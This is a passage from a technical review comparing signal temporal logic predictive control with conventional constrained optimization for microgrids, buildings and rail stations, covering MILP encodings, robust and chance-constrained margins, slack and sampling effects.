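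The voltage leaves its range as soon as the load increases, so the two-second rule is equivalent to requiring |ΔV| ≤ 0.01 at every step from two seconds onwards. A fair baseline would be conventional MPC with that limit, the same storage and the same objective. It would have the same acceptable plans, and therefore the same best plan, so the faster recovery comes from the deadline and the stronger storage, not from stating the deadline in signal temporal logic.

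Taousser and colleagues argue that meeting a time limit without temporal logic takes trial and error. This is true if the engineer can only adjust weights in the cost function, but ordinary MPC also accepts time-dependent constraints.

### The hardware-in-the-loop test

All the results above come from simulation. Tu, Du and colleagues (2018) warn that simulations that leave out measurement delay, noise and sampling can differ greatly from reality. The margins in these studies are small enough for that to matter. When the frequency falls at 1 Hz per second, a measurement that arrives 15 milliseconds late is wrong by 0.015 Hz, which equals the entire correction that Zhang and colleagues needed for their model error.

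Ferrari Maglia, Olama and Ollis (2020) took the method from simulation to a 24-volt laboratory platform in *Hardware-in-the-loop Testing of Signal Temporal Logic Frequency Control in a Microgrid*. The platform has two wind turbine generators and one diesel generator, the same combination and turbine type that Zhang and colleagues simulated. In the experiments, the measured frequency closely followed the simulated frequency and stayed within the limits of the STL specification.

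This laboratory result is better evidence than another simulation, because delays and noise could have caused the rule to be violated when the margins were so small. It suggests that the simplified model can be accurate enough for control when the equipment is known and the disturbance is planned. However, the test used a very low voltage, and full-size engines, turbines and communication links may behave differently. Agreement with a simulation also does not show whether a retuned governor or a pair of fixed limits would have kept the frequency in range just as well.

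### Later work

Oak Ridge National Laboratory continued to see some practical potential in the method, which its *Provision for Guaranteed Frequency/Voltage Range and Time Requirements in Microgrids* lists as an invention with a licensing contact. However, there seems to be no published trial at a working microgrid, and work from 2025 and 2026 that builds directly on the method is hard to find.

*Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments of a Microgrid With a Grid-Forming Battery Inverter*, by Pratt, Prabakar and Symko-Davies, describes a shift from conventional generators to inverters for setting a microgrid's voltage and frequency. An inverter is an electronic converter with no heavy rotor, and it can change its power output much faster than a diesel engine. A controller designed for the slow response of an engine governor would need a new model and probably much shorter time steps, which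 would make a large MILP harder to use.

Simple frequency rules remain a strong alternative on this newer equipment. Gilbert, Hill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory used a hardware-in-the-loop test to study "frequency-watt" control, in which inverters adjust their power according to the measured frequency, much as a governor does. Such a rule needs no forecast of the disturbance and no optimization while it runs.

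Timed formulas can still be useful for testing the settings of a simple controller. An alternative abstract of *Synthesizing Distributed Energy Resources in Microgrids with Temporal Logic Specifications* describes using MTL to choose a deadband, the range of small frequency deviations to which a device does not respond. The formula describes when low-frequency protection would disconnect customers, and the researchers look for deadband settings that avoid this.

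*Formal Online Resiliency Monitoring in Microgrids* (Beg, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) uses MTL to monitor a microgrid during physical faults and cyberattacks, including attacks that feed false data to the controllers. A monitor can check the relay formula at the start of this section just by recording how long the frequency has been out of range, without a prediction model or binary variables.

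## Scheduling storage, renewables and grid exchange

The slowest layer of a microgrid's control schedules the battery, the generators and trade with the main grid, typically a day ahead in steps of 15 minutes to an hour. Battery losses affect whether a trade is profitable. If a battery loses 10% of the energy during charging and 10% of the remainder during discharging, it returns 0.81 kWh for each kilowatt-hour bought. Electricity bought at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at night therefore costs 12.3 cents per kilowatt-hour delivered, and storing it saves money only if the later price is higher than that.

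### Binary variables in ordinary schedules

In *Energy Efficient Microgrid Management using Model Predictive Control*, Parisio and Glielmo (2011) wrote this task as a MILP by hand. Their simulated microgrid has four generators, solar panels, a 100 kWh store and a connection to the main grid. Each hour requires six binary decisions: whether each generator is on, whether the store is charging or discharging, and whether the microgrid is importing or exporting. A 24-hour plan therefore has 144 binary variables.

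The store needs one because its losses depend on the direction of flow. Let P be the power going into it, negative when it discharges. The stored energy changes by η_c·P in one direction and η_d·P in the other. The method introduces a binary variable δ, equal to 1 for charging, and a variable z that stands for the product δ·P. A linear program cannot multiply two unknowns, so six rows enforce the product instead, where C is the maximum power (these leave out a tiny tolerance in the original):

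−C·(1 − δ) ≤ P ≤ C·δ

−C·δ ≤ z ≤ C·δ

−C·(1 − δ) ≤ P − z ≤ C·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the first line allows only charging and the last sets z equal to P. If δ = 0, only discharging is possible and z is 0. In both cases, the stored energy changes by η_d·P + (η_c − η_d)·z, apart from a small constant loss. Six similar rows give the cost of grid power, which is bought and sold at different prices.

These two binary variables are often unnecessary. Suppose the microgrid buys at 20 cents and sells at 8. With P as the imported power, the cost is always the larger of 20·P and 8·P, which a cost-minimizing program can express with two linear constraints and no binary variable. For storage, an engineer can use separate charging and discharging powers and allow both at once. With the battery above, charging at 10 kW while discharging at 8.1 kW leaves the level unchanged and wastes 1.9 kW, so no optimal plan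 does it while electricity has a positive value. The binary variable matters when waste becomes profitable, for example when prices are negative. The generators, which account for 96 of the 144 binary variables, do need them because a running engine must deliver at least its minimum power.

Parisio and Glielmo also include minimum running and stopping times, using the same kind of constraints that kept the room cool for 30 minutes in the second section. These constraints add no variables. In a one-day simulation with exact forecasts, each solve took at most 6.1 seconds, well within the one-hour time step. Letting the controller cut flexible loads between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. lowered the demand peak by up to 11% and the cost by 18%.

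### Tests on physical microgrids

Parisio, Rikos and Glielmo applied model predictive control to an experimental microgrid in Athens, and report that it was feasible and effective in the experiments (*A Model Predictive Control Approach to Microgrid Operation Optimization*, 2014). Raman and colleagues first published their STL controllers the same year, but ran them only in simulation. Parisio, Rikos and Glielmo later extended their method to account for uncertainty, and also ran this version on an experimental microgrid (*Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Economic/Environmental Operation Management of Microgrids*, 2016).

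For a more recent laboratory test, described in *Hybrid Model Predictive Control Framework for Efficient Operation of a Five-Port Converter*, Mallick, Mondal and colleagues (2025) built a 2 kW direct-current microgrid with twelve solar panels, a 5 kWh battery and a supercapacitor, which stores little energy but delivers it very quickly. A programmable power supply imitated a fuel cell, and the researchers calculated the level of its hydrogen tank instead of measuring it. The optimizer runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, and plans ten steps ahead. The researchers expect each solve to take less than a minute, well within the usual 15-minute interval.

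The difficult part is the electrolyser, which refills the tank by making hydrogen from electricity. Its manufacturer has set it to start when the tank falls to a lower limit, here 30%, and stop when the tank reaches an upper limit. The controller can influence when it runs only indirectly, by using more or less hydrogen.

Mallick and colleagues put the switching rule inside the optimization and compared this controller, in simulation, with a simpler one that applied the rule outside the optimization. On a day of real solar and load data, the simpler controller ran the fuel cell late in the evening without predicting that this would start the electrolyser. The extra load arrived when the battery was low, and the controller had to cut off 2.54% of the day's demand. With the rule inside the optimization, the controller left the fuel cell off during that hour and cut no demand. One day is a small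 sample, but the difference clearly came from where the rule was applied and did not depend on whether the rule began as a formula or as hand-written constraints.

In the laboratory, the controller also planned ahead for a fall in demand. It ran the fuel cell beforehand until the hydrogen level dropped from 36% to 30%, so that the electrolyser's 200 W load came on at a convenient time. In another test, the researchers suddenly cut the solar power to zero. The supercapacitor supplied the missing power until the optimizer could react at its next step, and the voltage dipped by 7.2%.

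### The electrolyser rule written twice

The electrolyser is a good test of notation because its hand-written constraints come from a controller that ran on hardware. In the table, "low" means the tank is at or below its lower limit, "full" means it is at or above its upper limit, and "next" stands for ◇[1, 1], the following time step.

| Rule in words | STL formula | Row written by hand |
|---|---|---|
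| A low tank starts the electrolyser | □ (low ⇒ next on) | on(k+1) ≥ low(k) |
| A full tank stops it | □ (full ⇒ next not on) | on(k+1) ≤ 1 − full(k) |
| Otherwise it keeps running | □ (on and not full ⇒ next on) | on(k+1) ≥ on(k) − full(k) |
| Otherwise it stays off | □ (not on and not low ⇒ next not on) | on(k+1) ≤ on(k) + low(k) |

Both versions need three binary variables per step, or 30 over ten steps. Four more rows per step tie "low" and "full" to the hydrogen level and bring the hand-written version to 80 rows. The general encoding from the second section produces 230 rows if the software applies it literally, even when "not" and "next" add no rows. These 230 rows reduce to the same 80, much as the room's rows did.

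The formulas are somewhat easier to check. Mallick and colleagues derived their rows from a truth table, and two of its eight printed entries contradict the rule. One starts the electrolyser when the tank is full, and the other stops it when the tank is low. The rows are correct despite these misprints, which would have been hard to miss in a line such as "low ⇒ next on". Much of that clarity comes from the names, however, and the right-hand column of the table is nearly as readable.

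Changing the 30% limit means changing one number in either version. Suppose the manufacturer adds that the electrolyser, once started, must run for at least an hour. With 15-minute steps, the STL version gains one formula:

□ (not on and next on ⇒ □[1, 4] on)

Writing this by hand takes three more constraints per step, on(k+j) ≥ on(k+1) − on(k) for j = 2, 3 and 4, and no new variables. In both versions, if a small tank fills within the hour, one rule requires the electrolyser to stop and the other requires it to continue, so no plan satisfies both. Neither notation specifies which rule takes priority, so someone has to decide.

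This rule belongs in the model of the equipment rather than in an STL specification, because the electrolyser follows it regardless of the controller. If an engineer put the rule in the specification and allowed small violations, the optimizer could plan for the electrolyser to stay off when the tank is low, even though the real one would start.

### A railway station with a direct-current microgrid

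A braking train can generate electricity, but only in short bursts that the station must immediately use, store or pass on. In *Power management via STL specifications of a DC microgrid integrating renewables*, Takayama, Saoud and Iovine (2024) use STL to coordinate this energy with renewable sources, the main grid and storage devices with different characteristics. The formulas describe how these parts should work together across several levels of control, and an MPC controller turns them into a mixed-integer problem. The researchers report that the approach was effective in numerical simulations, but their abstract gives no baseline, cost saving or solution time.

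Whether such a station needs timed logic depends on the rule. As an illustration, suppose a supercapacitor holds 6 kWh and each braking train delivers 4 kWh. The natural requirement is to have room for the next train:

□ (train braking ⇒ stored energy ≤ 2 kWh)

With a timetable, this is a scheduled bound like the occupied-room rule, so it adds one ordinary limit for each arrival and no extra binary variables. If trains may be up to five minutes late, the limit also applies for those five minutes. The controller would need binary variables for a rule that depends on its own choices, such as "after the battery switches from charging to discharging, it must not switch back for 30 minutes".

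Conventional methods already address many of the same problems without STL. Pierrou and Hug (2023), in *Integrating Optimal EV Charging in the Energy Management of Electric Railway Stations*, combined storage, braking energy, renewables and car charging in a numerical study of the station at Chur in Switzerland. Their method significantly reduced the average daily operating cost over many scenarios and kept the load within its peak limit. The *Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* (2026) points to recent work on keeping storage from filling up, which is the purpose of the supercapacitor rule above. For direct-current microgrids, *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025) describes a formulation whose logical constraints reduce voltage fluctuations and unnecessary battery switching, again without STL. Comparing STL with a conventional method on the same station,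 with the same objective, would be easy, but no such comparison seems to exist.

*Iterative Optimization-based Control of a Class of Mixed Logical Dynamical Systems* (Takayama, Saoud and Iovine, 2024) proposes an iterative method to avoid drawbacks of solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). In a numerical study of a microgrid with energy losses, the method was significantly faster than the MILP on longer horizons and avoided the abrupt and volatile behaviour that the MILP sometimes showed.

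*STLCCP* (Takayama, Hashimoto and Ohtsuka, 2023) describes an earlier method in which iteration can replace binary variables. The method replaces the nonconvex part of the problem, which comes from "or" and "eventually", with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new plan. It may find a plan that is only locally optimal, whereas a MILP solver can prove how close its plan is to the optimum. There is little reason to give up that guarantee when the scheduler has 15 minutes to solve a problem as small as Parisio and Glielmo's.

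### Operating rules for the French grid

In *Making temporal‑logic control practical*, Takayama summarizes a case study with Saoud, Iovine and Sandou that translates into STL the written rules that operators already use for the French sub-transmission grid. The rules cover battery cycling, changes in flow limits and several levels of overload. Takayama's CentraleSupélec page lists a conference version from December 2025.

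Overload rules suit the language well. A power line can carry a small overload for longer than a large one, because it takes time to heat up. With invented numbers, and with F as the flow in percent of the line's normal limit, a rule might be

□ ◇[0, 20 min] (F ≤ 100) and □ ◇[0, 5 min] (F ≤ 110) and □ (F ≤ 120)

Adding another overload level takes one more short formula. If a programmer generates the constraints with a loop instead, it takes one more entry in a table of limits and durations. The people who wrote the operating rules could probably check the formula more easily than the loop. They might also notice that a momentary dip below the limit restarts the count of overload time even though the line is still hot, as with the circuit breaker in the first section.

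The French controller carries past measurements forward and tightens its constraints to allow for disturbances and delays. It also reports a separate robustness margin for each part of the specification, so operators can see which requirement has failed and by how much. Conventional constraints can provide the same information, but an engineer has to write extra code to trace violated rows back to the rule they came from. The separate margins would plausibly save that work, even if the schedule is no better.

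Takayama calls the project the first real industrial deployment of STL. The summary includes no operating period or live-grid measurements, so it does not yet provide evidence from a working site comparable to the Athens tests.

The group's 2026 work adds a second layer of control, because a planner that checks its formulas only at each time step cannot guarantee that they hold between steps. The planner handles goals that the system must eventually reach, while a fast controller keeps the system within safe limits at every moment. A reference governor between them adjusts the planner's targets to ones the fast controller can safely follow. The researchers validated the design on a storage system that combines a battery with a supercapacitor.

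## Forecast errors, sampling and what is guaranteed

A plan that satisfies a formula does not guarantee that the real system will, which is why the French grid controller tightens its constraints. Raman and colleagues proved their guarantee for requirements of the form "always φ", where φ has a bound of H steps. The complete run satisfies the requirement under four conditions:

- The optimizer finds a plan in every round.
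- The model predicts the system's response exactly.
- The forecasts of weather, occupancy and demand are exact for the next 2H steps.
- The requirement applies only at the sampled moments.

The article leaves uncertain forecasts to future work and treats the time between samples as outside its scope. The theorem is still useful because it rules out mistakes in the translation and the replanning, such as the moving deadline described in the second section, but it does not protect against a wrong forecast.

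### A forecast that is 1 °C too warm

Suppose the Indiana house must stay at or above 20 °C all evening, and the forecast puts the effective surrounding temperature θ at 12 °C. The cheapest plan holds the house at exactly 20 °C with (20 − 12)/0.7 = 11.4 kW of heat. If θ is really 11 °C, the temperature after an hour is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (11 + 0.7 × 11.43) = 19.8 °C

(θ depends partly on the walls and floors, so the outdoor forecast would have to be wrong by more than 1 °C to cause this.) The table shows the next hours if the forecast stays 1 °C too warm.

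| Hour | Original plan, no replanning (°C) | Replanning every hour (°C) | Replanning, aiming for 20.2 °C (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.80 | 19.80 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 19.64 | 19.80 | 20.00 |
| 3 | 19.51 | 19.80 | 20.00 |

Replanning keeps the shortfall from growing but doesn't remove it, because the controller corrects the last error and then makes the same one again. A single reading of 19.8 °C also makes "always at least 20 °C" false for the whole run.

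A margin of 0.2 °C solves the problem here. When the forecast is right, the margin requires 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 kW of extra heat, or 2.5% more. The published fixes differ mainly in how they choose such a margin.

### Planning for the worst error

If the error in θ never exceeds 1 °C, the largest possible shortfall after k hours is 1 − 0.8^k °C. A plan is safe if its predicted temperature is above 20.2 °C after one hour, 20.36 °C after two and 20.49 °C after three. This limit approaches 21 °C for later hours.

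Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, extend this idea to any STL formula, for linear systems with bounded disturbances. They first rewrite the formula without "not", for example by turning "not T > 24" into "T ≤ 24", so that raising the margin of a predicate can never lower the margin of the formula. They then calculate the lowest margin each predicate could have at each step under any permitted disturbance. If the formula holds for these lowest values, it holds for every permitted disturbance. The optimizer still checks only one trajectory, so the problem is about as hard to solve as with an exact forecast.

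The method can be overcautious because the lowest values may not all be possible at once. Suppose at least one of two rooms must be at most 24 °C, the plan puts both at 23.4 °C, and unexpected sunshine can add one degree in total, divided between them. In the worst case each room gains half a degree and reaches 23.9 °C, so the plan is safe. The method adds the full degree to each room, gets 24.4 °C in both, and rejects the plan. This extra caution arises only with "or", "eventually" and "until". In a formula built only from "and" and "always", every limit must hold in its own worst case anyway.

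Sadraddini and Belta tested the method in simulation on a small abstract system rather than a building. One variable had to enter each of two separate ranges at least once in any five consecutive steps. With disturbances of up to 0.2, a controller that ignored them sometimes violated the formula, while the robust controller satisfied it throughout the 30-step run. With disturbances of up to 0.5, the robust controller could not find a plan over its six-step horizon, and shorter horizons worked better.

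That result complicates the second section's advice to use a longer horizon. With worst-case forecasts, uncertainty accumulates over the horizon, so a longer horizon can leave no acceptable plan.

*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) uses a less cautious alternative. The software holds a plan fixed and searches for the disturbance that gives it the smallest margin. If the plan fails under that disturbance, the software uses this counterexample to look for a better plan. Sadraddini and Belta object that such a loop may never end, and that accounting for many counterexamples makes the problem too large to solve.

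### Requiring a probability

A worst-case margin guards against errors that may almost never happen. Under a chance constraint, the requirement only has to hold with a stated probability, such as 90%.

For a single limit with normally distributed errors, the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit with a margin. Let m be the planned temperature and σ the standard deviation of the prediction error. A normal variable falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean with a probability of 10%, so

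P(T ≥ 20) ≥ 0.9 holds exactly when m ≥ 20 + 1.28·σ

The model of the Indiana house had a typical one-hour error of 0.41 °C. If σ has that value, the planned temperature after one hour must be at least 20 + 1.28 × 0.41 = 20.53 °C. The constraint stays linear because the margin doesn't depend on the plan.

σ grows with the forecast horizon. If each hour adds an independent error and 80% of the accumulated error carries over to the next hour, the variance after k hours is 0.41² × (1 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^(2(k−1))). Satisfying the limit at every hour of a day also takes more margin than satisfying it at one chosen hour. A simple and safe method divides the permitted 10% chance of violation equally among the 24 hours, which raises the factor from 1.28 to 2.64.

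| Hours ahead | Standard deviation (°C) | Lowest planned temperature, 90% at that hour (°C) | Lowest planned temperature, 90% over all 24 hours (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 20.53 | 21.08 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 20.67 | 21.39 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 20.75 | 21.55 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 20.88 | 21.80 |

Holding the house at 21.8 °C instead of 20 °C takes over a fifth more heat. The plan needs this margin because it is never corrected along the way. A controller that measures the temperature and adjusts the heating can use less. *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings* (2025) includes future corrections in the calculation, though it does not use temporal logic. These corrections make future heating power uncertain too, so it needs its own chance constraint. In the Indiana house, making up a shortfall of 0.53 °C within the next hour takes 3 kW, which the heating system must hold in reserve.

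The table is also valid only if the errors are independent. If the forecast is too warm all evening, as in the first example, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

### From one limit to a whole formula

*Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, by Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues, splits a chance constraint on a whole formula into chance constraints on single limits. For "and" and "always", the method divides the permitted probability of failure among the parts, as in the last column of the table. For "eventually" and "until", it treats each step at which the condition could first become true as a separate case, and requires an equal share of the total probability from each case.

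This second rule can be very strict. Suppose a room must be cool at one of three samples with a probability of 90%. An equal split requires a 30% chance that the room is first cool at each of the three samples. Applied literally, this rejects a plan that is certain to cool the room by the first sample. The researchers note that unequal shares make the rule less strict, but letting the optimizer choose them makes the constraints nonlinear and hard to solve for long formulas.

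The last step turns each individual limit into a linear constraint. For normally distributed disturbances, the method uses the formula above. For others, it uses an inequality that holds for any distribution and needs only the disturbances' range and bounds on their average. The resulting margins are wide. For a single error between −1 and +1 °C with an average of zero, the margin at 90% probability is 2.1 °C, more than twice the largest possible error. The method becomes competitive with worst-case planning only when many independent errors partly cancel.

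The horizon shrinks because the task has a fixed end, so each round of planning covers only the time that remains. Past temperatures stay in the formula.

### A simulated day with random disturbances

Farahani and colleagues tested the method on a model with five wall and room temperatures, one of which the controller had to regulate. They simulated 23 hours in half-hour steps, with random disturbances of up to ±1.5 degrees. The room had to stay between 66 and 72 °F (18.9–22.2 °C) at all times. Whenever it was occupied, it also had to reach 67–69 °F (19.4–20.6 °C) within two steps and stay there until people left. The controller had to satisfy the whole formula with at least 90% probability, while trading off air flow against the expected margin on the occupancy rule.

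The formula held in all 200 simulated runs, a violation rate of zero. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, give a formula that helps to interpret such a result. If a fixed plan passes n independent random tests without a failure, its true probability of violation is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

n ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε))

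Twenty-nine tests, all successful, are enough to show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 10%. Applying the same formula to the 200 runs gives a violation probability below about 1.5%. The controller was therefore much more cautious than the 90% target required, and probably used more energy than necessary. The bound holds only for disturbances like those in the simulation.

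In 6.5% of the runs, the tightened constraints had no solution at some point, but the controller still succeeded because it also tried to increase the margin. The controller used 18% less fan energy on average than an STL controller designed for the worst case. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a 12-hour task and normally distributed disturbances, the saving was 80%, and the average computing time was 19 seconds, compared with 33 for the worst-case controller. The saving therefore depends heavily on the set-up. Both experiments measure the benefit of accepting some risk rather than the benefit of STL, because neither included a conventional controller with chance constraints.

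*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* takes the margin from past errors without assuming a shape for their distribution. For example, if the largest forecast error is known for each of 99 earlier days, the 90th smallest of these errors is a margin that will cover a new day with a probability of at least 90%. Scaling the errors lets one margin cover the whole period, so the permitted risk does not have to be divided among hours. The guarantee requires the new day to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so a margin learned in mild weather may be too small in a heat wave.

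### When no plan satisfies the formula

Larger margins make it more likely that no acceptable plan exists. A cold house can cause the same problem even when nothing is uncertain. If the Indiana house is at 18 °C and must reach 20 °C within an hour, its full 20 kW of heating brings it only to 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × (12 + 0.7 × 20) = 19.6 °C. The solver then finds no solution and supplies no heating command.

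Raman and colleagues suggest accepting a margin slightly below zero. In the example, accepting −0.4 °C makes full heating a valid plan. Sadraddini and Belta let the optimizer determine how far below zero the margin must go. They add the same slack variable to every predicate and penalize it heavily, as in a conventional soft constraint.

Adding slack turns a hard requirement into a soft one. The optimizer can always return a plan, but finding one no longer shows that the original formula will hold. Engineers therefore have to record the slack, or a controller that relaxes its formula every evening will appear to meet the original requirement.

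A single slack variable also relaxes the constraint more than necessary. If the first hour requires a slack of 0.4 °C, the plan can leave the house at 19.6 °C all evening without further penalty, and minimizing the heating cost favors doing so. Conventional soft constraints usually have a separate slack for each step, so every cold hour adds to the penalty. Replanning removes the problem when the next hour's formula no longer covers the failed hour, but a timed rule may still cover it. Sadraddini and Belta mention separate slacks as an option that requires more tuning.

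Wu and Lyu distinguish repairs that relax a limit, change a time interval or give up part of the formula. For the 30-minute comfort rule, the controller could accept 24.5 °C, allow 40 minutes, or drop the rule and keep only the 26 °C cap. In their driving simulations, they relax limits and set a maximum for each relaxation. The maximum preserves some of the requirement's meaning, but the problem can again have no solution.

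Relaxing constraints suits comfort limits better than protection limits. A resident may not notice if the temperature is half a degree outside the limit for an hour, but a protective relay will disconnect a generator at its own threshold regardless of the slack in the optimizer. The controller therefore needs a separate emergency action for protection limits, such as cutting some of the load.

### Between the samples

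All the guarantees so far apply only at the sampling times. For a room, this often matters little. In the one-room model, with constant heating and weather during each step, the temperature moves in only one direction between samples, so if it is within a fixed limit at both ends of a step, it is within that limit throughout. Weather that changes during a step can break this pattern, but heat storage keeps the effect small. Half an hour of unexpected sunshine at 5 kW would warm the Indiana house by about 0.4 °C.

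The margin for error is smaller for microgrid frequency. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the frequency could change by 0.02 Hz between samples, more than the correction they needed for their model error.

Timed rules add a problem, because a violation can begin just after one sample and end just before another. *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for power lines, using metric temporal logic for the original rules and linear temporal logic for their sampled versions. A line must not be overloaded for more than ten minutes at a time, and the controller checks it every five minutes.

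The obvious sampled rule is that if the line is overloaded at one check, it must be clear at a later check within ten minutes. Suppose an overload lasts from minute 1 to minute 14. The line is overloaded at the checks at minutes 5 and 10 and clear at the check at minute 15, so the run passes even though the overload lasted 13 minutes.

Cheng and colleagues therefore strengthen the rule. Let n be the time limit κ divided by the sampling interval Δ, rounded down. When a check finds an overload, at least one of the next n − 1 checks must find the line clear. At most n − 1 checks in a row can then find an overload. Even if the overload started just after the check before these and ended just before the check after them, it lasted less than n·Δ, which is at most κ. In the example, n = 2, so a line overloaded at minute 5 must be clear at minute 10.

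Slow sampling makes the strengthened rule much stricter:

| Sampling interval (minutes) | Overloaded checks allowed in a row under the ten-minute limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 |

When the controller checks every six minutes, the rule forbids any overload at the time of a check, even if it would have ended within seconds. Sampling faster relaxes the rule but requires more computation.

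The original rule forbids blackouts at any time. Checking only at the sampling times is enough if every blackout lasts longer than the sampling interval. This is plausible for a blackout that takes a crew an hour to repair, but not for a brief interruption that equipment clears automatically.

Cheng and colleagues found that a simulated grid with a learned controller satisfied the strengthened overload rule with a probability of 0.8912. The original rule therefore holds with at least that probability, and possibly a higher one, since some harmless overloads violate the strengthened rule. This is a sound way to transfer a result from samples to continuous time, but a grid operator would need a much higher probability.

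Sampling an "eventually" formula can err on the safe side, rejecting a good plan because the required event happens between two samples. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) point this out in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*. They add variables to the model that track the formula continuously, and test the method on simulated motion, including a quadrotor's flight. The idea comes from earlier work without temporal logic, in which an extra variable grows whenever the system exceeds a limit, even briefly, and the optimizer has to keep it from growing.

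### The same limits without the logic

Conventional MPC also depends on forecasts, can reach a state where no plan meets its constraints, and checks those constraints only at sample times. Methods for handling these problems in conventional MPC already exist, and some have worked in occupied buildings.

The house controller in *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* combined several of these repairs. It considered multiple scenarios for hot-water use, required a high probability of staying within the limits on electrical current, made pessimistic forecasts of heat from sunshine and people, and replanned using new measurements. The first three repairs all add a margin.

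*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) presents a method that guarantees the running system meets its chance constraints. The method is also recursively feasible, which means that if the first round has a solution, every later round has one too. In a simulated four-room building, it kept all temperatures within their comfort limits, even though the disturbances were not independent from one step to the next.

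Such guarantees still rest on assumptions about the disturbances. Shi and Jones warn that these assumptions often fail in real buildings, where forecast errors persist, occupants behave unpredictably and the equipment is nonlinear. One response is to adjust the margin according to observed violations. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) reports that average violations matched the chosen limit in experiments. With violations allowed 5% of the time, energy use fell by 11 to 30% in four cases compared with a cautious default controller. Shi and Jones describe a test of this method in a working campus building, where the saving was 20.5%.

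These repairs are easiest to apply to fixed limits. A common way to ensure that a plan always exists is to require each plan to end in a set of states from which the system can stay within its limits indefinitely. For the Indiana house and a lower limit of 20 °C, the set is every temperature of at least 20 °C, as long as θ never falls below 6 °C, because 20 kW is then enough to hold the temperature. For the 30-minute comfort rule, the set must also include the time already spent above the limit, because a room at 25 °C is acceptable if it has just become warm but not if its 30 minutes are about to run out. In 2015, Sadraddini and Belta called the general version of this problem open for STL. An engineer who writes the same timed rule by hand also has to solve this problem.

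## Comparison with conventional constrained optimization

If two controllers use the same cost function and their constraints allow exactly the same plans, they have the same optimal plan. An STL controller can therefore outperform a conventional one only if the two differ in some way, such as in the excursions they permit, their penalty weights or the equipment they control.

### A fair comparison

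A fair test needs three controllers with the same model, forecasts, cost function, horizon and solver. The first keeps a fixed comfort band. The second may leave the band for up to 20 minutes, under constraints an engineer wrote by hand. The third follows the same 20-minute rule, written in STL and translated into constraints by software.

In the earlier solar house example, letting the temperature leave the band was enough to increase solar use. A study that compares only the fixed-band controller with the STL controller would find the same gain and might wrongly credit STL for it.

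In practice, the two 20-minute controllers may not perform identically. If the solver stops once it is within 1% of the optimum, equivalent constraints can produce plans whose costs differ by about 1%. A time limit can cause a larger difference, because some automatic encodings take much longer to solve. The test results should therefore include solver times as well as energy use.

Simulation suits this comparison better than a field test, because real weather makes small differences hard to detect. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) compared conventional MPC with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from the results of its actions. Each ran for about a month in the occupied Indiana house, in different winters, and produced 23 usable days of data. MPC saved 18.1% of heat pump energy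 (95% confidence interval 4.4–30.9%) and reinforcement learning saved 20.9% (2.6–38.3%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

Statistical uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of days. Narrowing the MPC interval from about ±13 percentage points to ±2 would take some 44 times as much data, or about 1,000 days with MPC alone. In a simulation, every controller can face the same weather, but the simulator should be more detailed than the controllers' own model. Otherwise, the test will miss modelling errors like the one Zhang and colleagues had to correct in their microgrid.

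The test must also measure comfort. The savings above account only for outdoor temperature. When Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature instead, the savings fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for reinforcement learning. More than a third of the MPC saving and about three-fifths of the reinforcement learning saving seem to have come from keeping the house cooler. The residents reported discomfort three times under reinforcement learning. A timed STL rule can also save energy by letting the temperature drift, so a study that reports only energy would overstate the rule's benefit.

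*Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) tests energy and comfort together. In one comparison, a predictive controller used 1.53 MWh less per day than the default controller (p = 0.002), and a simpler analysis would have overstated its savings. The estimated comfort difference of 0.75 °F (0.4 °C) was not statistically significant (p = 0.5). This does not prove that comfort was equal, because noisy data can hide a real difference.

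The two 20-minute controllers should perform equally well, so testing the engineers would be more informative. Researchers could give two groups the same comfort rules in plain English and have one group write them in STL and the other in an ordinary modelling language. The researchers would time both groups, check their work against temperature traces already known to satisfy or break the rules, then change a deadline and repeat the exercise. Nobody seems to have published such a study for building or grid controllers.

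### What the published tests compared

The table lists the main published STL controllers for buildings and power systems. A test isolates the effect of using STL if the baseline controller has the same requirement, model, objective and equipment but uses hand-written constraints.

| Controller | Kind of test | Baseline | Isolates the logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues, library room | Simulation | None | No |
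| Raman and colleagues, two-area grid | Simulation | Same controller, different deadline | No |
| *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, one room | Simulation | STL controller that plans for the worst case | No, both use STL |
| *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, public hall | Simulation | Other versions of the same controller | No, all use STL |
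| Wu and colleagues, homes that track solar power | Simulation | Improvement reported without a figure | Impossible to judge |
| Xu, Julius and Chow, storage after a short circuit | Simulation | No storage input | No |
| Xu and colleagues, storage and wind | Simulation | Precomputed plan without feedback | No, both use the formula |
| Zhang and colleagues, wind support | Simulation | Same optimization without the timed rule | Partly |
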